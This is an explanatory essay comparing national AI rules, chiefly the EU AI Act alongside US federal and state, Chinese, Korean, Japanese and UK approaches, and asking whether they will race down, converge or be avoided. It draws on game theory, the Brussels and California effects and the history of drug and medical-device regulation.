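# Divergent national AI rules: will safety standards race down, converge or be avoided?

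## How do national AI rules differ, and what could follow from the differences?

The European Union (EU) has one broad statute on artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no comprehensive federal law, but many of its states have AI laws. China has a series of narrower regulations, South Korea and Japan each have a framework statute, and the United Kingdom has no general AI law. A few companies sell much the same models in most of these places, so a rule in one country can change what a company or another government does elsewhere.

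People disagree about the direction of those effects. Some expect lax rules to weaken strict ones, some expect strict rules to spread, and others expect companies to seek out the rules that suit them. It isn't obvious in advance which of these outcomes would be bad, because strict rules can block products people need as well as dangerous ones. Regulators have faced the same problem with medicines and medical devices for decades, and we can test the predictions about AI against that record.

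### What could follow

In a race to the bottom, governments lower standards in response to one another, to attract or keep business, until each has laxer standards than it would choose if the others kept theirs. Suppose two neighbouring towns want the same street market. One cuts its food-hygiene inspections to win the stallholders, the other does the same to win them back, and both end up with fewer inspections than either council wanted. By this definition, a government that relaxes a rule because it has decided the rule's burdens outweigh its benefits is not in a race, even if its neighbours relax theirs in the same year.

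Convergence means that rules in different jurisdictions become more alike, whether they end up strict, lax or in between. For example, most countries now require drivers to wear seat belts, though no world authority ordered them to. Convergence is called harmonisation when governments bring it about by agreeing on common technical requirements.

Under fragmentation the rules stay different, so a developer must meet several sets or leave some markets. Wall sockets, for example, still differ between countries, so travellers carry adapters. American technology companies already complain about differences between US states. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) presents the argument of a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that companies working across state lines face varying definitions, obligations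 and enforcement standards, which raise their costs. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but differing rules do raise costs. The burden is heavier for start-ups, which usually can't pay lawyers to track dozens of regimes as multinationals can.

Regulatory arbitrage happens when a company places an activity where the rules are laxer while still selling to, or affecting, people elsewhere. A driver does this on a small scale by registering a car at a cousin's address in a district without an emissions test, while the car still pollutes the driver's own district, where the test is strict. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala gives an older example of merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Marwala argues that AI developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country might move development to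 another, but names no developer that has done so.

These outcomes can occur together, and one can lead to another. A race to the bottom, if completed, is a form of convergence on lax rules. Arbitrage needs fragmentation, because companies gain nothing by moving between countries with identical rules. If enough companies practise it, the governments that lose business have a motive to loosen their own rules, which can start a race to the bottom. Rules can also converge on one issue while differing on others. In the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Xiaotong Sun finds that the EU, China and various US states are all moving towards mandatory labels on AI-generated content, but differ on much else, including how far the state should intervene.

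Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, anticipated most of this before the AI Act existed. Smuha argued that countries competing to lead in AI will also compete through their rules. A good regime can attract business, because companies value legal certainty and customers buy what they trust, so the competition might push governments towards a better balance of protection and innovation. It might also set off a race to the bottom. Smuha also observed that rules in some domains were already converging, and that a government that declines to legislate has still made a regulatory choice, since it leaves the matter to the market and to the designers of the technology.

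### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk.

At the top, the Act bans nine uses outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial-recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

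High-risk systems, the next level down, are legal but carry heavy duties. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, judges creditworthiness or examines visa applications, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Their providers will have to manage risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and documentation, and arrange for human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The level below carries only a duty of openness, so a chatbot's users, for example, should know that they are talking to a machine. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, carries no new obligations, and the Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems in this group.

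A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any substantial modification. In many cases the provider does this assessment itself. Regulation 2026/1744 notes that, among the listed sensitive uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, so the maker of a hiring or exam-scoring tool will assess its own product. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

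General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have too many uses to fit well into a scheme based on use, so the Act sets separate duties for their providers. These duties have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, pass technical information to the companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. If a model poses "systemic risk", for instance by making large cyberattacks or biological weapons easier or by escaping human control, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Following a voluntary code of practice is one accepted way to show compliance. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations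 (single arithmetic steps), but a provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

In the EU, no official has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover, but it relies largely on what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several civil-society groups and researchers, who complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the means to verify them. The Commission plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models before they go on sale and to have the new arrangements working by 2027.

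The Act binds many companies that have no office in Europe, mainly through two provisions in the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The first covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. The second covers providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. For example, if a Canadian company runs CV-screening software on servers in Toronto and sends only the scores to a bank in Frankfurt, the Act applies even though the software never leaves Canada. According to the preamble, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the second provision is meant to prevent circumvention. The preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which is narrower than the article's "used", and this leaves some doubt about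 whether the Act covers a company that did not intend its output to be used there.

The Act does not apply to systems purely for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those that exist only for scientific research. It also does not cover research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### Rules elsewhere

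eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes US federal AI policy as almost entirely executive orders and voluntary pledges. Under a June 2026 order, developers can choose to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. On 29 September, the heads of the major AI companies signed an accord at the White House that pledges independent audits and board-level oversight but carries no penalties. Older laws, such as those on discrimination, fraud and medical devices, still apply when AI is involved.

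The states have filled much of the gap, against President Trump's wishes. Jones reports that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI bills. California and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's law requires these developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, according to Center Forward (2026). Colorado's law instead covers automated decisions about people. The state has since narrowed it (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*), and the law firm Proskauer notes that the state's attorney general was still proposing rules to implement it in August 2026. Other state laws are very specific. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists a North Dakota law against using an AI-powered robot to stalk someone and an Oregon law that bars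 AI agents from using the title of registered nurse. A company's obligations therefore depend a great deal on where its customers live.

China has no single AI statute either, though its rules apply at an earlier stage than most. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees separate regulations for different kinds of service. Before launching a public generative AI service that could sway public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, so the filing works much like a licence. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label synthetic content with both a visible mark and one in the file's metadata. Rules on AI companions followed in July 2026. They aim to curb emotional dependency, and they ban digital clones of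 real people made without consent. The content rules serve political censorship as well as safety, which makes it hard to place China on a single scale from lax to strict.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the European law in outline. It sets duties for "high-impact" uses and safety obligations for the largest models, requires labels on generated content, and covers foreign companies that serve Korean users. Its penalties are much smaller, though. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. A company with a worldwide turnover of $100 billion could be fined $3 billion under the European law for neglecting its duties on general-purpose models.

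Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases of harm and issue guidance. The United Kingdom leaves AI to the regulators of each sector, who apply existing law in areas such as data protection, financial services and medical products. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers.

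| Regime | Who must comply | What the check covers | Before or after release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers whose systems or outputs people use in the EU | Risk management, data, documentation, human oversight | Before sale, with surveillance after; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models | Providers that place models on the EU market | Documentation and copyright; for systemic risk, also evaluations, incidents and security | No official approval; AI Office can investigate after release | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
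| US, federal | Developers that volunteer | Government access to the most powerful models | Before | None |
| US, states | Varies; frontier developers in California and Illinois | Varies; safety disclosures, audits, chatbot rules | Mostly after | Varies; up to $1 million per violation under California's frontier law |
| China | Providers of AI services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content, labels | Filing before launch, supervision after | Correction orders, suspension, fines |
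| South Korea | AI businesses that serve Korean users, including foreign ones | High-impact uses, largest models, labels | Mostly after | Up to 30 million won |
| Japan | Companies, in general terms | No fixed check; government can investigate | After | None in the Act |
| United Kingdom | Whoever existing law binds | Depends on the sector | Depends on the sector | Depends on the sector |

### How medicines and devices reach the market

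Unlike a new AI model, a new drug needs government approval before anyone may sell it. After laboratory and animal tests, the company needs a regulator's permission to try the drug on people. Phase 1 trials give it to a small group, often a few dozen healthy volunteers, to learn about safety and dose. Phase 2 trials test it on up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 trials usually enrol hundreds or thousands, and assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the drug. The company then submits all the results, along with evidence about its factories. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the file and decides. For most new drugs in the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and the European Commission grants an authorisation that holds in every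 member state. The company bears the burden of proof throughout, and monitoring continues once the drug is on sale.

How closely regulators check a medical device depends on its risk class. The FDA uses three classes. Most products in the lowest, such as bandages, need no review before sale. In the middle class, which includes infusion pumps, the maker usually has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which often takes no new clinical trial. The highest class, which includes heart valves, generally needs clinical evidence and a formal approval. The EU has four classes, and most devices need no government decision. Makers of the simplest devices declare their own compliance. For the rest, the maker hires and pays a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to check whether products meet EU requirements. The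 notified body examines the technical file and the company's quality system, and if it issues a certificate, the device can be sold across the EU with a CE mark. The maker may choose a notified body in any member state.

The AI Act borrows a good deal from this second model. The Commission says that the Act's risk classes follow existing EU product-safety law, and the Act uses the term "notified body" for the outside organisations that assess some high-risk systems. AI software that counts as a medical device can fall under both the AI Act and EU medical-device law.

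Medicine is a useful comparison for AI partly because its rules take a similar legal form, but the similar economic situation is probably a better reason. Drug and device makers are global firms that choose where to run trials, build factories and launch first, while the regulators who deal with them are national and have separate legal powers. These regulators also decide under uncertainty, since a rare side effect or a failing implant may show up only after thousands of people have used the product. Medicine also has a much longer regulatory record. American law has required drug makers to show safety before sale since 1938, and Europe's first common rules on medicines date from 1965 and its device directives from the 1990s, whereas the oldest duties in the AI Act have applied for less than two years. The comparison needs care, because a drug is a fixed substance with a defined use and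 a general-purpose model is not.

### Product rules and process rules

How easily a company can avoid a strict rule depends heavily on whether the rule covers the product or the way it is made. A product rule, such as a limit on lead in toy paint, governs what is sold in a market, so foreign and domestic toymakers must both follow it to sell there. A process rule, such as a minimum wage for factory workers, governs how or where something is made, so a toymaker can avoid it by building the factory in another country and shipping the same toys back.

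So arbitrage mostly threatens process rules. A company that dislikes a product rule can lobby against it, comply or give up the customers, but moving its headquarters won't help. Governments can sometimes turn a process rule into a product rule by making the process a condition of sale. Drug regulators do this when they inspect foreign factories and refuse medicines from those that fail. This requires inspectors and some cooperation from the country where the factory is.

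The AI Act is mainly a product rule, since its duties depend on sale or use in the EU. It does attach some process requirements to sale. For example, a provider of a general-purpose model has to document how it trained the model, even if it did so in Texas. But the Act largely doesn't cover what happens before release, or a model that a company outside the EU keeps for its own use there, as long as none of the output is used in the EU. A government worried about the training itself, or about what a powerful model might do inside the laboratory, would need a process rule, which a developer could avoid by training somewhere else.

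## When does competition between jurisdictions lower standards, and when does it raise them?

A company's freedom to move weakens rules only if governments relax them in response. Whether a government benefits from doing so depends partly on what other governments do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to show when governments will undercut one another.

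### A game between two governments

Suppose countries A and B must each choose strict or lax rules for chemical factories. The table shows each country's score for the results, counting jobs, tax revenue and health, with A's score first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict as well and 4 by being lax, because some of B's factories move to A. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. So A does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose lax rules and get 1, though each would get 3 if both stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Richard Revesz, a legal scholar who criticises the theory of the race to the bottom, describes it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state rationally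 picks a standard that is too lax because states can't coordinate.

A promise to stay strict wouldn't help, since each country would gain by breaking it. A higher authority can solve the problem by taking away the lax option. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, gives the example of child labour in the United States. Early in the twentieth century, northern states hesitated to restrict it because they feared factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. Congress eventually set a national minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. Countries usually have no such authority above them.

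Now suppose a strict country penalises suppliers from a lax one, perhaps with extra inspections at the border. The score for undercutting then falls from 4 to 2, and the other scores stay the same.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A now does better by being strict too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Once both countries are strict, neither gains by changing alone, so the penalty can keep them strict. But neither gains by changing alone when both are lax either, because a lax country doesn't penalise anyone. A would still fall from 1 to 0 by tightening its rules alone, so the penalty can't get two lax countries to tighten theirs.

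Under the original scores, A did not need to guess what B would do. With the penalty, A does best by matching B, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks that B will be strict with probability p, being strict gives A an average of 3p, and being lax gives 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Being strict gives the higher average if p is more than one half. A treaty or a credible public commitment could therefore keep both countries strict even without a court to enforce it, whereas both would have broken it under the original scores.

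The scores are assumptions, and they produce a race only because companies move in response to the rules and because both countries end up worse off when both are lax. Critics of the theory dispute each of these points.

### How strict rules can spread

Even when no one is trying to punish lax countries, a large market can have an effect similar to the penalty in the game, because companies must meet its rules to sell there. David Vogel, a political scientist, calls this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Swire recounts that in 1970, American law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. In 1990, Congress tightened the national limits to California's level and allowed California to go further. Four years later, twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced that they would adopt California's newer limits.

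Vogel explains this largely by what companies want. A carmaker that already builds cleaner cars for California has less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and may even support them if its competitors sell only in laxer states. Domestic producers may also ask for a strict standard because they can meet it more easily than foreign rivals. Once companies have met a standard in one place, they can no longer argue that it is impossible. Vogel doesn't claim that the stricter outcome is always better. A standard that local producers helped to write may mainly protect them from competition, and consumers then pay higher prices.

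Anu Bradford, a law professor, extended the idea to the EU and named it the Brussels effect. Its de facto form occurs when companies apply EU rules worldwide, and its de jure form when other governments copy the rules into law. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that companies will adopt one jurisdiction's rules globally only under five conditions:

- The market must be large compared with what companies can sell elsewhere. An EU directive on recycling and toxic metals in cars influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.
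- The government must have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to fine or exclude companies that break them.
- It must want strict rules. Until the 1980s, the United States often had the stricter consumer and environmental standards, and European firms adapted to those.
- The thing it regulates must be unable to move. European consumers mostly stay in Europe, whereas a heavy tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres.
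- Companies must find it costly or impossible to split their products or conduct by market, a condition that Bradford calls non-divisibility.

The first four conditions get companies to obey the strict rule inside the strict market. The rule spreads further only if the fifth also holds. Sometimes treating markets differently costs too much, and Dow Chemical chose to make its entire output comply with the EU's chemicals law. In other cases it is legally impossible. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after American authorities had cleared it, and the two companies couldn't merge in only part of the world. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford adds that some companies could sell different versions of their products but don't, because they don't want to tell some customers that others get better protection. By contrast, film distributors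 used region codes to sell different DVDs in different places, and an employer can easily pay a European minimum wage in Europe and less elsewhere.

The Brussels effect can also spread bad rules abroad. A Cato Institute review of Bradford's later book objects that EU policymakers often don't add up the costs of their rules in advance. If so, companies may be exporting those costs too. Where two regulators are each stricter on different points, a company that sells a single product worldwide may follow a combination of rules that neither government asked for.

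### What a single company would do

Suppose a company earns 100 a year, 20 of it from a market with strict rules. Changing its product to comply would cost 6. If it then sold the new version everywhere, it would lose 1.6 in its other markets, where some customers prefer the old one. If it kept the old version for those markets, running two versions would cost another 5. If it left the strict market, it would lose the 20.

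| | One strict version everywhere | Two versions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 − 6 − 1.6 = 92.4 | 100 − 6 − 5 = 89 | 80 |
| A separate version costs only 1 | 92.4 | 100 − 6 − 1 = 93 | 80 |
| Compliance costs 25 | 100 − 25 − 1.6 = 73.4 | 100 − 25 − 5 = 70 | 80 |

In the starting case, the company sells the strict version everywhere, so people in lax countries get the stricter product even though their governments have done nothing. If a separate version costs only 1, the company sells a different version in each market, and the strict rule protects only people in the strict market. If compliance costs 25, the company withdraws from the strict market. Customers there lose the product, which may be good or bad depending on how dangerous it was, and everyone else keeps the old version.

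The choice between one version and two depends on whether running a second version costs more than the sales the strict version would lose elsewhere. Compliance costs don't affect that choice, because the company pays them either way, but they do affect whether it stays at all. With the other numbers as in the starting case, this company leaves if compliance costs more than 18.4.

The company's choice also depends on market size and regulatory capacity. If the strict market brought in only 5 of the 100, the company would earn 95 by withdrawing, more than it could by complying. And if the regulator rarely caught anyone, the company could keep selling the old version illegally. To deter that in the starting case, the cost of being caught, multiplied by the probability of being caught, would have to exceed 7.6.

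People disagree about which row of the table AI belongs in. For example, in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) doubts that the AI Act will spread as EU data-protection law did.

### Why product rules resist a race

Companies can't escape a product rule by moving, and governments gain little by relaxing one. Their exporters get no advantage in strict markets, and foreign companies can sell the laxer product in the home market too. But if a government relaxes a process rule, its producers can make everything more cheaply, including goods for strict markets, and foreign companies have a reason to move there.

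A strict government can't easily penalize imports made under weaker pollution rules. Swire imagines California trying to stop imports from a Nevada factory with lax pollution controls. California would have to monitor smokestacks in Nevada, probably with that state's permission. Californian producers would press for a tariff well above the real difference in costs. The tariff would also face a challenge under the US Constitution, which limits discrimination against goods from other states. International trade rules in 1996 raised similar obstacles to import bans based on how foreigners made a product. Swire therefore concludes that the California effect covers only a small part of environmental law and leaves out factory pollution and the destruction of forests and wetlands.

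People and firms can also avoid product rules. Customers who live near a border can shop on the other side, so a strict rule is harder to sustain in a small state such as Delaware than in California. Some products are themselves mobile. Swire notes that if California alone had required oil tankers to have double hulls, shippers could have avoided the rule by unloading in other states.

Product rules resist a race to the bottom, but when they differ between jurisdictions they break up the market, and manufacturers lose the savings of making one product for everybody. Revesz (1997) points out in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* that goods made under different process rules can trade freely. Differences in process rules therefore trouble companies less, and these are also the rules that governments are most tempted to undercut.

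### Can competition between governments be a good thing?

Revesz argues that competition between American states is much less worrying than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. States that compete for industry are in effect selling companies the right to locate there. We usually think competition between sellers is good for everyone, and Revesz argues that it isn't clear why this case should be different.

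The argument relies on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and an environmental standard. New investment raises wages, but attracting it means accepting lower taxes or more pollution. Suppose a slightly stricter standard would cost the average resident $200 a year in wages. The government should tighten the standard if residents value the cleaner air at $300, and relax it if they value the cleaner air at only $100. It stops adjusting the standard when the lost wages equal the value of the cleaner air. Relaxing the standard beyond that point would attract more factories, but residents would lose more from the pollution than they gained in wages, so the government has no reason to undercut its neighbours. Competition also pushes the tax on capital down to the cost of the services that companies use. Oates and Schwab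 show that both the standard and the tax are socially optimal.

Revesz accepts that real states depart from this model, but says that the resulting rules can be either too lax or too strict. A large company may be able to win lax rules by playing states off against one another. A state with something that companies badly need, such as a unique harbour, may be able to impose rules that are too strict. A national minimum helps only when rules are too lax; when they are too strict, a national maximum would be more useful. Revesz also warns that if a national government fixes environmental standards, states may compete in other ways, for example by relaxing other rules or cutting the taxes that pay for public services.

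In reply, Swire points to three assumptions in the model: officials can measure the costs and benefits of a rule, pollution stays inside the state that causes it, and governments do what their residents want. All three often fail. Clean air has no market price, smoke drifts over borders (as some harms from AI would), and a few factory owners can organise more easily than millions of people who each breathe slightly dirtier air. Revesz answers that these problems are real but don't come from states competing for industry. A state would still let its smoke drift to its neighbours even if factories couldn't move. And if industry outlobbies the public in state capitals, it may do so in Washington too. Swire concedes not having compared the two levels of government in detail.

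Kirsten Engel, another of Revesz's critics, surveyed people who set or influence state environmental standards. Nearly a third of the regulators said their state had changed a standard when another state's was less stringent, and slightly fewer said it had done so when another state's was stricter. The answers also suggested that a substantial minority of states relaxed standards to attract industry. Other studies had found that these standards had little effect on where companies located, so Engel concluded that states were giving up environmental quality for almost nothing. Revesz responds that the original standards may have been too strict, and that a small effect on location could still be worth having. Both are possible, but Engel's evidence fits poorly with the Oates and Schwab model, in which officials know how much investment a laxer rule will bring.

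The disagreement is partly about words. Swire separates whether competition makes rules laxer from whether the result is worse. In American company law, for example, New Jersey and Delaware relaxed their restrictions on companies to attract them, and scholars on both sides agree that competition made the law more permissive. William Cary argued in 1974 that this helped managers at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter replied that a company under a bad law would find it harder to raise money and its share price would fall, so managers had good reason to choose a state whose law suited investors. Competition can also make rules too strict. Swire's example is communities that each refuse to host a facility, such as a waste plant, even when it would do more good than harm overall.

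*Interstate Competition and the Race to the Top* (Adler, 2012) argues that even people who want stricter rules should welcome competition between states, because it helps governments discover which policies people want. This works best where people can see a policy's results fairly soon. It works less well for preventing rare disasters, because a state with lax rules may look successful for many years before one happens.

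### Do the largest powers decide?

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, considers agreement between powerful governments more important than races or market pressure. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), an online magazine, he argued that effective global rules emerge if the governments of the largest markets agree, and that any coordination will be incomplete if they don't. He had in mind the United States and the EU, which together accounted for 41% of world imports, according to a review of his book in Ethics & International Affairs (2007).

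Whether these governments agree depends mainly on adjustment costs, meaning the costs of moving from a country's existing rules to new ones. These costs are high when a rule affects people who can't easily change their trade, such as farmers, because they will fight the change politically. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the EU both wanted stricter financial standards and got them by working through small clubs of rich countries, although developing countries faced high adjustment costs. The two disagreed on genetically modified crops, neither gave way, and the rest of the world split between them.

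Access to medicines is the hardest of Drezner's cases. In 2001, campaigners persuaded governments to endorse public-health exceptions to international patent rules, apparently against the wishes of the large powers. Drezner argues that the victory didn't last, because the United States and the EU later narrowed the exceptions, and the United States signed trade deals with even stronger patent protection.

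Bradford disagrees with Drezner about what happens when the large powers want different rules. She argues that if the five conditions hold, companies will follow the stricter power's rules whether or not the other government changes its own. Some American farmers, for example, grow only the genetically modified crops that the EU has approved, because keeping two kinds of crop apart from the field to the ship costs too much. Both scholars can be right about this case, since Drezner looks mainly at what governments require and Bradford at what companies do. Company behaviour matters more for safety in the short run, but a company that follows a foreign rule only to save money will stop when making separate products for each market becomes cheap enough, unless its own government has also adopted the rule.

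Ann Florini, replying to Drezner, also in Cato Unbound (2007), called his work a valuable contribution but denied that it overturned anything, because political economists had long put states at the centre of their explanations. She suggested testing the theory on climate change. The list of large powers also needs updating, since China's market is now far larger than it was in 2007. Drezner's reasoning implies that a third power with different interests should make global agreement harder to reach.

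### What the evidence shows

Researchers have looked for races to the bottom for decades and found few clear ones. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, company law and banking. A race requires companies to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to set rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that these two conditions rarely hold together. Much more often, politics inside each jurisdiction produces a patchwork of different rules, much as towns differ in taxes and schools and people settle where the mix suits them. When rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than competition.

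Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, reached a similar result for the environment. They followed 40 policy measures in 24 industrialised countries from 1970 to 2000 and found that the countries' policies had converged a great deal. International harmonisation was the main cause, and the exchange of ideas between governments also contributed a good deal. Competition didn't seem to play any role. Limits on the heavy metals that factories could release into rivers became stricter and more alike, partly because governments learned from one another. Hungary, for instance, copied Germany's standards. This goes against the usual theory, which predicts that process rules like these will loosen when no international law sets binding limits.

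These results don't prove that undercutting is harmless. Holzinger and colleagues studied fairly rich countries, many of them in the EU, which can order its members to harmonise. Competition may have done little damage there because common rules already limited how far countries could undercut each other. A study of written standards can also miss a government that keeps a strict law but tells its inspectors to enforce it leniently.

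Evidence from American states points the same way. *Environmental Regulation Competition and Carbon Emissions* (Cui, Ding and Li, 2022) summarises two earlier studies. Matthew Potoski found that some states had adopted stricter air standards than the federal government required. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found that states responded to their neighbours' environmental costs, usually within two years, but only when those neighbours had stricter rules to begin with.

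Studies of other fields reach different conclusions. In finance, according to Bradford, Beth Simmons found that countries with lenient bank capital and accounting standards had an incentive to adopt stricter ones because foreign investors preferred them. In competition law, Eleanor Fox's *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism* describes both a race to the top and a modest race to the bottom. William Magnuson's *The Race to the Middle* argues that American states often settle on moderate rules instead. Companies want familiar rules that are compatible across states, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention.

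Cui and colleagues' study shows that the effect of competition on standards depends greatly on what governments are competing for. Chinese local officials had long tended to relax environmental rules to attract investment, since their careers depended heavily on economic growth. The national government then gave environmental results more weight in promotions. Cui and colleagues found that after the Communist Party's 2012 congress, local governments competed to be stricter, and that the stricter rules reduced carbon emissions. They identify the new promotion criteria as one of the main reasons.

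## How did drug regulators come to share standards, and did the standards fall?

Drug rules in rich countries became stricter and more alike well before any international body tried to align them. The thalidomide disaster started the process. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of women who had taken the sedative during pregnancy gave birth to babies with malformed limbs. Governments that had let companies sell new drugs with few checks came under pressure to examine drugs before they went on sale.

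### How American rules spread

The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held out for better evidence that the drug was safe, but the disaster abroad still changed American law. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had proposed a bill to control the industry and lower drug prices but found too little support. After thalidomide, Congress passed a revised version in October 1962 without most of the provisions on prices. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained oversight of their trials. Before the law, a company could give an experimental drug to any qualified investigator if it was labeled as experimental.

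Europe's first common directive on medicines followed in 1965 and required approval before sale. *A review of the differences and similarities between generic drugs* attributes much of the impetus for it to thalidomide. Britain's Medicines Act of 1968 did not come into force until 1971 and, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, covered only new drugs. Thousands of older drugs stayed in use while a committee reviewed them, which took until 1990.

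Much of the detail in these systems was American. Healthcare Economist's *How the FDA has influenced pharmaceutical regulation in other nations* (2019) summarises a table by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter of when other countries adopted American rules. The FDA wrote its rules on phased trials in 1963. Britain had similar rules the same year, the EU's forerunner in 1975, West Germany in 1978 and China in 1999. Thalidomide gave every government the same reason to act, so the dates alone don't prove that anyone copied. But governments acting independently would probably not have arrived at the same trial phases and much the same application procedure.

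Much of this influence came from the size of the American market, as Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2007). The United States was by far the largest market for drugs and the only major economy without explicit price controls on them. A company that wanted to recover the cost of a new drug therefore had to satisfy the FDA, which for many years would not approve a drug on foreign trials alone.

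This resembles the Brussels effect, but with the United States setting the standard. Bradford's condition of non-divisibility holds strongly for the evidence behind a drug, though not for the pill itself. A company can print a different label for every country at little cost. A phase 3 programme may take years and thousands of patients, so a company that has already run one to American requirements gains nothing by running an easier one for another country. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter pointed out that companies also abandon promising compounds in phase 2 because they expect the FDA to refuse them. Patients in other countries then never get those drugs, even if their own regulators would have approved them.

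### The drug lag

Critics soon argued that strict American regulation was keeping useful medicines from patients. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) found that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. The gap became known as the drug lag. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979) reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. High blood pressure causes strokes, so the delay may have led to many deaths.

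A follow-up study, *The drug lag*, covered 1977 to 1987. By then the difference was much smaller, with 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. But Britain still introduced 114 drugs first, against 41 for the United States, and on average it got cancer drugs 2.9 years earlier and respiratory drugs 5.1 years earlier.

Defenders of the FDA replied that some of the drugs Americans waited for were dangerous. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, found that over twice as many new prescription drugs came off the market for safety reasons in Britain as in the United States between 1971 and 1992. In a study reported by BioWorld, Sidney Wolfe of the American consumer group Public Citizen counted the deaths and injuries that led other countries to withdraw drugs the FDA had never approved. He concluded that the stricter American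 laws had saved many lives.

Neither side's figures settle the matter. Britain admitted more new drugs, so it would have had more withdrawals even if its regulators had been just as careful. If one new drug in 30 has a serious hidden flaw, a country that admits 300 will eventually withdraw ten, and a country that admits 150 will withdraw five. A better comparison would count how many patients the early drugs helped and how many they harmed, but nobody has a good count of either. The harm from admitting a bad drug is also easier to see than the harm from keeping out a good one, because a bad drug leads to case reports and lawsuits, while no one can identify the stroke patients whom a missing drug would have saved.

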